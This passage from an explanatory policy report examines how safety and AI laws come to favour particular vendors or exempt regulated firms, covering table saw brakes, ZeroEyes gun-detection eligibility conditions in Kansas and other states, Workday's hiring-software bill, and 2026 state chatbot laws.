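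The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule and formally withdrew it on September 29; any future action would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). As of 2026, no federal rule requires the technology. Feldman was by then the agency's acting chairman, and the CPSC later listed preventing a "would-be table saw monopoly" among its achievements. Consumer advocates warned that the withdrawals, which also covered rules for off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, would lead to more amputations and other injuries (ConsumerAffairs, *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*).

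The technology prevented serious injuries that guards had not, but the rule would have given one company great power over its competitors. A binding promise to license every necessary patent on FRAND terms would have addressed much of the concern about competition, though manufacturers of cheap saws would still have had to pay for the added parts.

### The seat belt

Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt, introduced in 1959, to hold both the chest and the hips with a single strap. When US rules began to require shoulder belts in the front outer seats of most new cars in 1968, competitors could use Bohlin's design without paying Volvo.

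Volvo opened its patent without waiting for a mandate, while SawStop's pledge depended on one. But Volvo had less to lose, because it sold cars and the belt was only one of many reasons to buy a Volvo. The brake was the main thing that set SawStop's saws apart. Legislators can't count on a small company with one main product to be as generous as Volvo was.

### Law that people must pay to read

The text of the law can also be privately owned. Under *incorporation by reference*, a statute or regulation gives a privately written standard legal force by citing it. For example, a building regulation can require wiring to follow a particular edition of the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. The government gets detailed rules without paying engineers to write them. AI laws have begun to cite private standards too.

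US policy on federal agencies' use of private standards defines *voluntary consensus standards* as ones whose patent owners have agreed to license their patents without discrimination, either for free or at a reasonable royalty. An agency that cites such a standard can gain some of the protection that an ordinary statute lacks, without having to negotiate those promises itself.

But the publisher of a standard usually owns the copyright and may charge for copies, so people may have to buy the rules they must obey. Federal regulations also incorporate only the edition they name, so if the publisher improves the standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency updates the citation.

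Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit organisation that posts legal materials online, challenged paywalls on standards that have become law in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, three standards organisations sued it for copyright infringement after it posted their standards. In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* that non-commercial posting of standards that have become law is fair use. The court noted that Public.Resource.Org had posted standards for years and that the standards organisations had not shown serious harm to their sales. The ruling did not cancel the organisations' copyrights or require them to give copies away.

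The European case concerned *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but a product that meets them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of EU law. Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four such standards, on toys and on the release of nickel, and the Commission refused on copyright grounds. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect them.

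Both rulings help people read the law, but neither gives them the right to use a patented method that a standard describes. A company could download the standard for free and still need a licence to comply with it.

### How far the cases apply to AI methods

The gasoline case could easily repeat itself with AI. A legislature might require a method based on the vendor's research, and the vendor might then raise its price after schools or hospitals have bought equipment and trained staff. Legislators can ask about patents and pending applications before they vote, as CARB could have done.

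A patent search may not reveal that a bill requires one company's method, because AI companies can keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. Secrecy avoids the public description that a patent requires, and it can outlast a patent if nobody else discovers the method. Competitors can still work out the same method themselves, but whether they can sell it depends on the wording of the law. In Kansas, a free licence to the favoured company's patents would not have been enough for a competitor whose product failed the other conditions.

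AI safety methods are also harder to test. The CPSC could push a probe into a saw and measure the cut in millimetres. An AI safeguard also has to withstand people who deliberately look for ways around it, so a product that passes a test when a bill becomes law may fail against a trick that someone invents a month later.

The older technologies changed slowly. Cars still use three-point belts more than sixty years after Volvo introduced them, and SawStop's brake did not become obsolete during the 22-year dispute over table saws. AI methods change much faster, and replacing software can be far cheaper than rebuilding a refinery. A law that requires an old safety method may therefore be the biggest obstacle to adopting a better one.

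## Eligibility criteria that only one product meets

Under the Kansas budget of 2024, schools could have spent state grants on a company's gun-detection software only if the company had a patent and customers in at least thirty states, among other conditions. Only one company's product met them all. By contrast, a table saw maker could in principle get around SawStop's patents by inventing a different safety device.

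A rule that software must work with a school's existing cameras excludes nobody if every seller's software already does. But a combination of conditions can exclude every firm except one, even if several firms meet each condition. For example, a bill might require sellers to hold a patent and run a monitoring centre. If only firms A and B hold patents, and only B and C run monitoring centres, B is the only firm that meets both conditions.

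### How a sales pitch became a list of conditions

ZeroEyes, a company in Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, sells software that looks for guns in video from school security cameras. When the software flags a visible gun, it sends the image to the company's operations centre. Staff there, mostly military veterans and former police officers, decide whether the threat is real and alert the school and the local police.

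*Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts* (Carpenter, 2024) reports that ZeroEyes hired lobbyists in Kansas and more than a dozen other states in 2024, including four in Kansas. That February, Kristey Williams, the Republican who chaired the Kansas House's school budget committee, invited the company's chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, to give a live demonstration. The hearing was "informational", so rival vendors had no chance to pitch. Carroll said that watching 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year, or about $260 a camera.

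Representative Adam Thomas first proposed naming ZeroEyes in the bill, Lieb and Hanna reported, and an early version did. The final version dropped the name and listed nine conditions. Carpenter found that many of them matched features ZeroEyes had described to the committee or on its website. Some of the wording also resembles the company's publicity. The bill specified a "software solution that integrates into existing security camera systems", and the ZeroEyes press release *Entirety of Funding Fully Allocated as Michigan Schools Prioritize Student Safety* describes a "software solution that integrates into existing digital security cameras".

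The Kansas Secretary of State published the full text of the conditions with the governor's veto message.

| What the software had to do or have | What the condition is about |
|---|---|
| Work with existing security cameras | Function |
| Hold a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology | Legal liability, and indirectly quality |
| Comply with information security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 type 2 | Data security |
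| Run through a constantly monitored operations centre with trained analysts | Checking and passing on alerts |
| Come from US developers who used no third-party or open-source data | Origin |
| Have a patent that includes a training database of real firearm videos | Ownership |
| Be in use in at least 30 states, with public and private customers | Size of the seller's business |
| Store, sell or collect no biometric or personal data | Privacy |
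| Detect three broad classes of firearm, 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations | How finely the software sorts guns |

A patent shows that an examiner thought an invention was new, but not that it finds more guns than a competitor's software. The Kansas condition also required a particular kind of patent, covering software with a training database of "frames of actual videos of firearms". A rival that trained its software on computer-generated pictures of guns would not have qualified, however accurate the software was.

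The federal designation comes from the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the Department of Homeland Security has approved. The department considers evidence that a product works, so the designation has some bearing on quality. But a company has to apply for it, and a good product may not have it yet. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic legislator in Iowa, objected to a similar condition there because the designation was meant to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one of them an advantage.

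The thirty-state condition measures sales. A seller whose software protected every school in Texas but none elsewhere would have failed it, and so would any new company. A firm that can't get state money because it operates in too few states will also find it harder to reach thirty. Jason Stoddard, who chairs a national council of school safety directors, told Lieb and Hanna that this was "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation. ZeroEyes easily met the condition. It was in 42 states by July 2024, according to *Kansas and Missouri Lawmakers Tried Funding AI Weapon Detection Technology* (Dunn, 2024).

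The required numbers of subclasses and permutations measure how many categories the software has, not how reliably it detects guns. It can help police to know whether an intruder has a pistol or a rifle, but software that sorts guns into 2,000 types could still miss half the guns that pass the camera. None of the nine conditions sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a time limit for sending an alert, which are the figures a school would most want to know.

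The data security and privacy conditions are clearly useful in a school, and a monitoring centre gives someone a chance to catch the software's mistakes before police arrive. Other conditions probably kept out ZeroEyes' competitor Omnilert, a Virginia company that also offered round-the-clock monitoring. Omnilert had applied for a patent on its technology and a federal designation but had neither. Its software was in hundreds of schools and watched 7,500 cameras in Baltimore County alone, but it wasn't in thirty states. "We would love to bid," Mark Franken, its vice president of marketing, told Carpenter.

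### The veto

The provision let schools spend the state's $5 million in safety grants only on defibrillators, gun-detection software that met the conditions, and cameras compatible with that software. Schools had to match the state's money dollar for dollar. They could still hire a different gun-detection company, but not with the grant. The education department was to publish a list of qualifying companies, and only one would have qualified at the time.

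All this took up one paragraph in a $6.6 billion school budget, which passed the House by 115 votes to 2 and the Senate by 35 to 2. A legislator who disliked the paragraph would have had to vote against funding the schools. But Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, could strike a single item from a budget bill and sign the rest, as The Lawrence Times' *Gov. Laura Kelly uses line-item veto to eliminate earmark for ZeroEyes* (2024) explained. Had the paragraph been in an ordinary bill, she would have had to accept or reject the whole bill.

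Franken had asked the governor's office to strike the conditions, and the governor vetoed them on May 15, 2024. In her veto message, she called the goal of helping schools get weapon detection "laudable" but said the conditions turned the programme into "a no-bid contract". The veto left the $5 million in place for other safety measures. For the previous year's grants, 188 districts had applied, requesting a total of $14 million.

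### What the company and the sponsors said

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told Lieb and Hanna, "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills." If legislators wrote the company in anyway, he thought it meant they were "doing their homework". His denial doesn't cover paying lobbyists or describing the product to legislators, both of which ZeroEyes did openly. The legislators then turned much of that description into conditions in a bill.

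Alaimo also defended the conditions, telling Dunn that they were non-negotiable if schools were to get the best technology, and that "some companies can provide gun detection at scale and others cannot". Scale is the best argument for the thirty-state rule, because a firm already serving customers across the country has shown that it can staff a large monitoring centre. But Kansas could have required that ability directly, by asking bidders to show that they could watch 32,500 cameras, the number that Carroll's own proposal covered.

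Williams defended the provision by telling senators that the state couldn't accept the delay of ordinary bidding with students' safety at stake. She also considered ZeroEyes' technology unique. "We do not feel that there was another alternative," she said. Whether the software prevents shootings is a separate question, but if it does, a year's delay could lead to deaths.

Bidding caused a substantial delay. Kansas funded a new programme in April 2025 and put the contract out to bid, and schools couldn't apply until January 2026, nine months later. But trying to avoid bidding caused a longer delay, because eleven months passed between the veto and the new programme. Williams could fairly reply that the governor caused that delay, but a sponsor who writes a bill around one company has to allow for the risk of a veto when estimating how long the process will take.

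### The same phrases in other states

Kansas did not invent its conditions. Some of them go back to a bill before the Michigan Legislature (2022).

That bill required software to be "organically developed and proprietary" to its seller, contain no third-party or open-source data and qualify as anti-terrorism technology. Michigan enacted much the same wording the next year, along with $3 million for schools, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Firearm detection software* (2023). On a web page about another Michigan funding law, ZeroEyes told schools that its software was the only product that held the federal anti-terrorism designation and met all of the law's requirements.

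Utah's 2023 law added requirements for a patent, a monitoring centre with "highly trained analysts" and successful use in other states, according to FindLaw's *State board procurement for school security software* (2025). Kansas later copied the patent requirement almost word for word and required use in at least thirty states. Unlike the Kansas provision, Utah's law did require the state school board to ask for bids, by June 15, 2023. But bidding offered little protection because ZeroEyes appeared to be the only firm that qualified. By January 2024, ZeroEyes and a local partner had the contract for all of Utah's public schools, according to Campus Security Today's *Utah State Legislature Funds Gun Detection Technology and Incident Management System* (2024).

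In 2024, similar wording appeared in bills in several more legislatures. A Louisiana bill required trained analysts and the federal designation, and included the ban on outside data. Lieb and Hanna found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company eligible under bills that passed in Florida and Iowa. The Florida legislation covered schools in two counties and cost about $929,000.

Iowa's legislators kept the federal designation but gave companies until July 1, 2025, to get it. This was a real concession to Omnilert, which had already applied, but it left competitors dependent on how quickly a federal department handled their applications. A company that entered the market after the deadline would get no grace period. Amendments in Colorado and Wisconsin went further and removed the designation from the bills, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal.

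Missouri's legislature offered $2.5 million in matching grants for software with the designation. Governor Mike Parson, a Republican, vetoed the money, partly to cut spending and partly because the item appeared "to describe a specific vendor's platform", according to StateScoop's *Missouri governor vetoes school surveillance tech bill*. He cited state laws requiring fair and competitive bidding. Governors of both parties had now rejected this approach for much the same reason.

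The laws in Michigan and Utah didn't last long either. Michigan repealed its section effective October 2024, and Utah repealed its own through a larger school safety bill, the Utah State Legislature's *School Safety Amendments* (2025). Omnilert has since advertised its gun detection to Michigan schools as eligible for the state's 2026 safety money. Repeal lets other companies compete for future purchases, but a school that has already connected its cameras to one company's monitoring centre may not want to switch.

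### A shorter list comes back to Kansas

Ten weeks after the Kansas veto, a model policy on gun-detection software came before ALEC, which finalised it on August 30, 2024, according to ALEC Exposed's *Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools* (2024). The policy left out the earlier criteria about the patent, the thirty states and the 2,000 permutations. It requires the software to detect visible guns, work with existing cameras, hold the federal designation, use no third-party or open-source data, and send its alerts through a monitoring centre that the vendor runs itself. The published text lists no author, but most of its phrases had already appeared in Utah's law.

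In February 2025 a Kansas House committee introduced a bill with the same five conditions in nearly the same words. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2381* (2025) would have set aside $20 million and let hospitals and other public bodies use the software as well as schools. Legislators then moved the idea into the state budget. The House added $7 million, the Senate removed it, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on $10 million for public schools only, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Office of the Attorney General* (2025). Kelly did not veto the $10 million.

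Unlike ALEC's text, the budget text in the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 125* requires software to be "fully designated" under the SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security also gives a more limited designation to promising products that still need testing, and ZeroEyes' press releases once described its designation as this kind. A competitor that had reached only that stage by 2025 would probably have failed the Kansas condition.

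This time three companies bid: ZeroEyes, Gades Sales of Wichita and CIS Data Services of Springfield, Missouri. HPPR's *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software in Kansas* (2026) reported that ZeroEyes won. The other two bids show that the shorter list didn't deter every other company, but not that either company's product met all five conditions. The financial details of the bids weren't public in November 2025, so it is hard to say whether competition lowered the price.

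Bidding produced performance targets, which the 2024 provision lacked. The state's request for proposals required software to catch at least 90% of visible, unholstered guns, with no more than 5% false positives, according to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025). The request also gave the vendor 60 seconds to check a detection and 60 seconds to deliver the alert. Any company could try to meet these targets, whatever its patents or sales. ZeroEyes had told KCUR that it doesn't publish how often its software gives false alerts, so outsiders can't easily check how it compares with the 5% limit.

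Schools lost some choice anyway. Senator Pat Pettey, a Democrat, complained that the legislature had stopped funding the general safety grants when it created the new programme, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (2025). The 2024 veto had kept that money available for door locks or radios, but a year later a district that wanted state safety money had to spend it on gun detection from the state's chosen vendor. Under the budget, state funding should also end after the 2026 fiscal year, so districts that want to keep the software will have to pay for it themselves.

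### Bills that leave the choice open

A Wisconsin grant bill named no vendor and let each school apply with its local police for up to $325,000 if the school provided matching funds of at least a quarter of the grant, according to WPR's *Wisconsin bill would give schools grants for gun detection software*. ZeroEyes testified at a committee hearing, as did Guardian School Security Systems, whose product uses radar to look for weapons under clothing. Omnilert lobbied for the bill.

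The bill's open wording also covered Guardian's radar, which two Republicans who voted against the bill said could amount to strip-searching students. A narrow description of camera software would have excluded the radar. The Assembly passed the bill with amendments that apply regardless of who makes the product. The technology must be designed to detect only weapons that pose an imminent threat, and schools must tell parents when they use it.

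By March 2026, legislators in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed requiring weapons detection at the entrances of every public school (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). Only Georgia's bill had passed a chamber. It would let schools use ordinary metal detectors or handheld wands, so it would not give one AI company the whole market. But every seller of such equipment would benefit, and schools would have to pay for staff and upkeep. An official in Cobb County, Georgia, pointed out that many districts had already committed their state safety grants to school police.

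### School maps and a phrase in the statute

Critical Response Group, a New Jersey company that makes digital maps of schools for emergency services, ran a similar campaign with conditions easier to defend. Its maps place a building's floor plan over an aerial photograph and add a lettered and numbered grid, so a police officer can tell a colleague which square to go to. The company adapted the idea from maps that US special forces use on raids.

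Critical Response Group hired lobbyists in more than 20 states, and many of the resulting laws and bills had nearly identical wording, according to an Associated Press investigation in Newsday. New Jersey's law required "critical incident mapping data", a phrase the company had tried to trademark. A trademark could have made it risky for competitors to advertise that they sold what the law required, though they could still have made maps. A State Police official said that when New Jersey looked for a contractor, the company had the only available product that met the legislature's criteria. The state had set aside $12.3 million for the work.

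The company's chief executive, Mike Rodgers, said that the standards created "a competitive, fair environment" for every vendor. The wording partly supports him. *School Mapping* (Longenecker, 2024), a presentation to Oregon legislators, lists ten conditions under the heading "Emergency Response Mapping Data Law". Someone must check the map by walking through the school, and the map must be printable, point to true north, and label rooms, stairwells and first-aid equipment. These conditions apply to the map, not to the size or patents of the company that made it, so a competitor could meet them by changing its product.

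Some of the ten still fit Critical Response Group better than others. One requires a grid with coordinates, which is central to the company's method. Another requires that schools and emergency services have permanent access at no cost beyond the original price. That protects schools from rising fees but would also rule out a competitor that charges an annual subscription.

The ten conditions set no schedule for updating the map, so a law could meet all of them and still leave police with an outdated map. Washington State began mapping its schools digitally about twenty years ago, but schools stopped updating the information, and the legislature ended the programme in 2021. David Corr, who ran the programme, said that for emergency crews "wrong information is even worse than lack of information".

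Competitors had more influence over these laws than Omnilert had in Kansas. Campus Security Today's *Critical Response Group Leads National Bipartisan Initiative* presents Wisconsin as the first state to pass a mapping law and the model for others. When Wisconsin later considered a bill to define "critical mapping data", Critical Response Group reported seven hours of lobbying and its competitor GeoComm reported 21, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Senate Bill 303*. Both companies supported the bill. The commission's lobbying record doesn't show what changes either company asked for, but GeoComm evidently found the definition acceptable.

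Delaware and Virginia chose Critical Response Group, Iowa hired GeoComm, and other states let local schools decide. Competitors also hired lobbyists to argue over the wording, and some legislatures replaced Critical Response Group's preferred phrase with the plainer "school mapping data".

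## Definitions and exemptions drafted by the regulated company

ZeroEyes gained from conditions that its competitors' products didn't meet. A company that expects to be regulated may instead want its product left out of the law. It can get this by helping to write the law's definitions and exemptions, without proposing any safety method.

Suppose a city requires monthly brake tests for delivery robots and defines a delivery robot as one that weighs more than 50 kilograms. A company whose robots weigh 48 kilograms can support any brake test, however strict, because its own robots are exempt. The limit may be sensible, since lighter robots do less damage when they hit someone. But if the company suggested the limit, the city should find out how many of the robots on its pavements weigh just under 50 kilograms.

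AI products are harder to classify than robots, which a bill can define by weight. The same chatbot can answer a customer's billing question and then discuss the customer's divorce. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and found that legislators were not converging on one definition. Small differences in wording could determine which companies had to comply.

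### Workday's model bill

More than half of Fortune 500 companies use Workday's personnel software. The company's model bill covered *automated decision tools*, software that uses AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In October 2023, Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse told Maryland legislators that he was holding "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. In January and February 2024, legislators in New York, Washington, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois and California introduced bills whose central elements closely resembled a confidential draft of Workday's bill that The Record obtained.

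Workday's involvement varied by state. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill with a press release in which Morse said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois, so the wording there may have come from another state's bill.

Bills in all six states included a nearly identical line that limited the rules to tools a company had designed and sold, or later adapted, specifically to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision about someone. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this a loophole that "swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses the software's output, stays in control and is responsible for the result.

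Whether that distinction works depends on what the person does. Suppose a hospital advertises five nursing jobs and receives 400 applications. Its software scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications, chooses 15 people to interview, and clicks a button to confirm the rejection of everyone else. The vendor markets the software as a way to help recruiters set priorities.

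The hospital can argue that the law doesn't apply, because the recruiter chose the 15 and confirmed every rejection. That is a fair description for the top 40, but nobody read the other 360 applications, so the software's ranking decided those. Even those applicants might not be able to show that the law covers the tool, because the definition depends on what the vendor developed and marketed it to do, and the brochure mentions only priorities. A court might not accept the brochure's description, but someone would first have to bring a case.

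At a second hospital with the same software, the recruiter might read all 400 applications and often pick people from low on the list. A human controls that decision, so Workday's distinction makes sense there. An outsider can't easily tell the two hospitals apart. Records of which applications the recruiter opened would show the difference, but the hospital and the vendor hold them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act* uses a looser test, which covers an AI system that makes the decision or is "a substantial factor" in it. The ranking would almost certainly be a substantial factor at the first hospital and might well be one at the second. The looser test also has a drawback, because a careful employer could face the same duties as a careless one.

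### Who checks the software

For the tools it covered, Workday's model bill relied on *impact assessments*, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own tool. Critics wanted independent audits. Scherer explained that an auditor is, at least in theory, an impartial outsider, whereas the six bills let the firm that built or used the software assess it.

The choice of assessor matters because the assessor has to decide what to measure. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 400 applicants are over fifty. Their average score is only slightly lower, at 68 against 70 for the younger applicants. But only people in the top 40 have a chance of an interview, and that group includes just five of the older applicants (5%), compared with 35 of the 300 younger ones (almost 12%). The hospital could truthfully report the averages, which an independent auditor would have less reason to prefer.

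Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that in California the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. Critics doubted that such offices had the time or expertise to police AI use in every workplace. Cody Venzke of the ACLU also objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue.

These gaps make each other worse. According to Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an employer who decided its tool was not a controlling factor wouldn't have to tell workers it was using it. A nurse whom the software ranked 200th would have no reason to complain to the attorney general, who would then have no complaint to investigate.

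Workday had a direct interest in how strictly states regulated hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, was suing the company, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said the lawsuit had no merit. The company also knew more about AI than most of the legislators it advised. Its lobbyist Jarrell Cook told Washington State legislators that most of them "are not running for office thinking about AI as often as we do".

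None of the six bills became law in 2024. Connecticut's bill passed the Senate, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Bauer-Kahan's bill passed the California Assembly, but she shelved it at the end of August.

Workday's definition would have narrowed the law, possibly so much that few employers would have had to test anything. It would not have written a safety method into the law. An employer could have tested its software for bias in any way it liked, and could also have hired an auditor.

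### Chatbots inside other apps

Two years later, a similar argument began over chatbots. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's SB 1546, which the legislature had just passed. All covered much the same dangers, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or have sexual conversations with children. Critics objected to the exemptions in the six states' bills, their limits on lawsuits and their rules about when a company should know that a user is a child.

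The comparison is clearest for Oregon, Colorado and Hawaii.

| | Oregon, as passed | Colorado, as introduced | Hawaii, in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI companions | Public AI services that mainly simulate conversation | Public AI services that mainly simulate conversation |
| Chatbot that is a feature of another app | No general exemption | Exempt | Exempt, though the definition also mentions integrated chatbots |
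| Who can enforce the law | People who suffer harm | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| When the rules for minors apply | Company knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Company knows or has reasonable certainty | Company knows or has reasonable certainty |

Oregon starts with a narrower category than Colorado. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot that helps with algebra and never asks how the pupil feels would probably fall outside this definition, but it would fall inside Colorado's.

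The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) considerably narrowed its own protections by exempting "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", provided that the larger product was not itself a conversational AI service. The bill would protect a fourteen-year-old who opened a separate chatbot app, but probably not if she had the same conversation through a chatbot button inside a photo-sharing app.

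Every bill in the group except Georgia's had an exemption of this kind, which Transformer said could benefit Meta and Google. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for openness about AI, told legislators that Google's Gemini and Meta AI would both be exempt, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD2 Testimony ECD 03 18 26* (2026). That overstates the problem, because both companies also offer their chatbots as separate apps, which the exemption would not cover. The exemption would matter most for people who use the chatbot inside an app they already use for something else.

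There are good reasons to exempt some chatbots. At the same hearing, the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, asked for a clearer exemption for customer service tools that answer questions about phone bills. But the Colorado and Hawaii bills already exempted chatbots limited to a narrow topic and products designed for businesses, so the main effect of exempting embedded features is to also exempt chatbots that consumers can talk to about anything.

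Hawaii's definition was also confusing. CTIA quoted it as expressly including systems integrated into a social media platform or another application, and then excluding features within another application. A company with a chatbot inside a social network could have argued for either reading, and would presumably have argued that its chatbot was excluded.

### Lawsuits

Under Oregon's law, a person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can order the company to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. The law firm Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the attorney general has no role in enforcing it. Under Colorado's bill, only the attorney general could have taken action, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. In Hawaii, total penalties were capped at $1 million per company, according to the Young People's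 Alliance, a youth advocacy group.

Jaisimha told Transformer that an attorney general may not have enough staff to enforce such a law and often has to ask for money. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection requested $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1 Testimony CPC 03 24 26* (2026).

Businesses have long argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. A weakness of Oregon's approach is that a person must suffer a loss or injury before suing. If a company offers a companion chatbot with no plan for suicidal users, nobody can sue until it has hurt someone. An attorney general could step in earlier.

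### Knowing that a user is a child

A boy without an account might tell a chatbot that he is nervous about starting seventh grade. In Oregon, the company would then have reason to believe he is a minor, so it would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, for example, simulating romantic interest in him. In Colorado or Hawaii, the company could argue that it was not reasonably certain he was a minor, since adults sometimes pretend to be children. Arizona's bill protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so it would not have covered him even if he had typed in his date of birth.

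The Young People's Alliance warned that under Hawaii's wording, a company could avoid its duties by never asking users their age and ignoring the clues they gave. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that the same wording might make companies feel forced to verify ages or collect too much data about how people behave. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said there was no way to verify that someone is a minor without invading privacy. The think tank ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) also opposes building chatbot laws around age verification, partly because it inconveniences adults.

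The privacy argument is strong against a law that makes every adult upload a driving licence to use a chatbot, but weaker against Oregon's rule, which can apply to what a user has already typed. These bills also required companies to respond when users mention suicide, so the companies had to analyse conversations anyway, although spotting one alarming message is less intrusive than estimating everyone's age from everything they write.

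### Google's role

Besides sharing a general structure, the Colorado and Hawaii bills listed the same six exemptions, in the same order and in almost the same words. This is strong evidence of a common source, though it doesn't show who wrote it. The source can't have been Oregon's finished law, because Colorado's sponsors introduced their bill on February 19, the day the Oregon Senate first passed its own.

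Two Hawaii State Legislature committee reports, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* and *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078*, list Google among those who testified in favour of the state's bill. Transformer reported that Google also backed the bills in Nebraska and Arizona, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at the March hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in writing the bills.

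Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but he described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. A company that makes the same requests in every state could produce matching bills without circulating a full draft. Transformer's evidence about Google is weaker than The Record's evidence about Workday, because The Record had Workday's own text, while Transformer relied on similar wording, public support and Bagchi's description.

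Two other facts count against treating the bills as one company's work. The Future of Privacy Forum listed Georgia's bill among those that required age verification, which much of the industry opposes. Hawaii's senators added limits on targeted advertising and the use of personal data. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and NetChoice, objected to those additions, and a third, the CCIA (2026), formally opposed the bill on April 1.

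### What the legislatures enacted

Hawaii's bill changed most at the end. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" throughout, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026). The new definition has the same three parts as Oregon's and no list of exemptions, so a companion inside a social network now counts. Many general-purpose chatbots may not count, because they don't ask unprompted questions about feelings. Governor Josh Green signed the bill on July 14, 2026.

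The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes some of what industry wanted. It keeps the "reasonable certainty" test and rules out private lawsuits to enforce the act, although a violation still counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under state consumer law. The legislature also declared that AI regulation should avoid making companies collect identity documents to check ages.

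The definition of "user" near the end of the act could matter as much as the exemptions did. The negotiators replaced "account holder" with the broader-sounding "user", but the act defines a user as a person who has or creates an account or profile. The extra protections for minors apply only to users, so the boy worried about seventh grade would still go without them if he had no account.

The Colorado law that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 29 addresses companies that never ask users' ages. It requires them to estimate ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Bagchi had feared a similar requirement in Hawaii. Advocates were delighted with Colorado's law, as the title of Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI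 Child Safety Law* (2026) shows. Two lawyers, Fox and Shah, were less enthusiastic in the title of their article a few weeks later, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026).

Nebraska's original bill stalled in committee, but the legislature passed chatbot rules as part of another bill, LB 525. This gave the CCIA, the trade group that opposed Hawaii's bill, an enacted law to offer legislators instead. *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026), published on a website run by the CCIA, recommended the law to other states and praised its list of exceptions, its lack of private lawsuits and its enforcement by the attorney general alone.

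Georgia and Idaho also had chatbot laws by June 2026, but Arizona did not, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). The paper puts Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the group with the broadest scope because their laws are not limited to companion chatbots. This grouping is accurate for the laws' opening definitions, but exemptions narrow what a law covers, and Nebraska's include voice assistants on consumer devices and chatbots limited to narrow topics.

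Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worried that weak bills would let legislators feel "they fixed the problem" while children remained unprotected. That is a real drawback of narrowing a law, but narrowing doesn't hard-code a safety method, because an exempt company can use any method or none.

These laws fix specific safety methods in the duties they impose. Oregon requires AI companions to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, and Hawaii's negotiators shortened a similar interval to one hour for companies that rely on periodic notices. If researchers found that a different kind of warning worked better, a company in Oregon would still have to send the reminders until the legislature changed the law. Oregon's bill fixed a method without including the exemptions that critics linked to Google, so the two problems can occur separately.

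### Moving age checks to the app store

Meta backed bills that give Apple's and Google's app stores most of the work of verifying users' ages. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas followed in May (Jones, *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle*, 2025).

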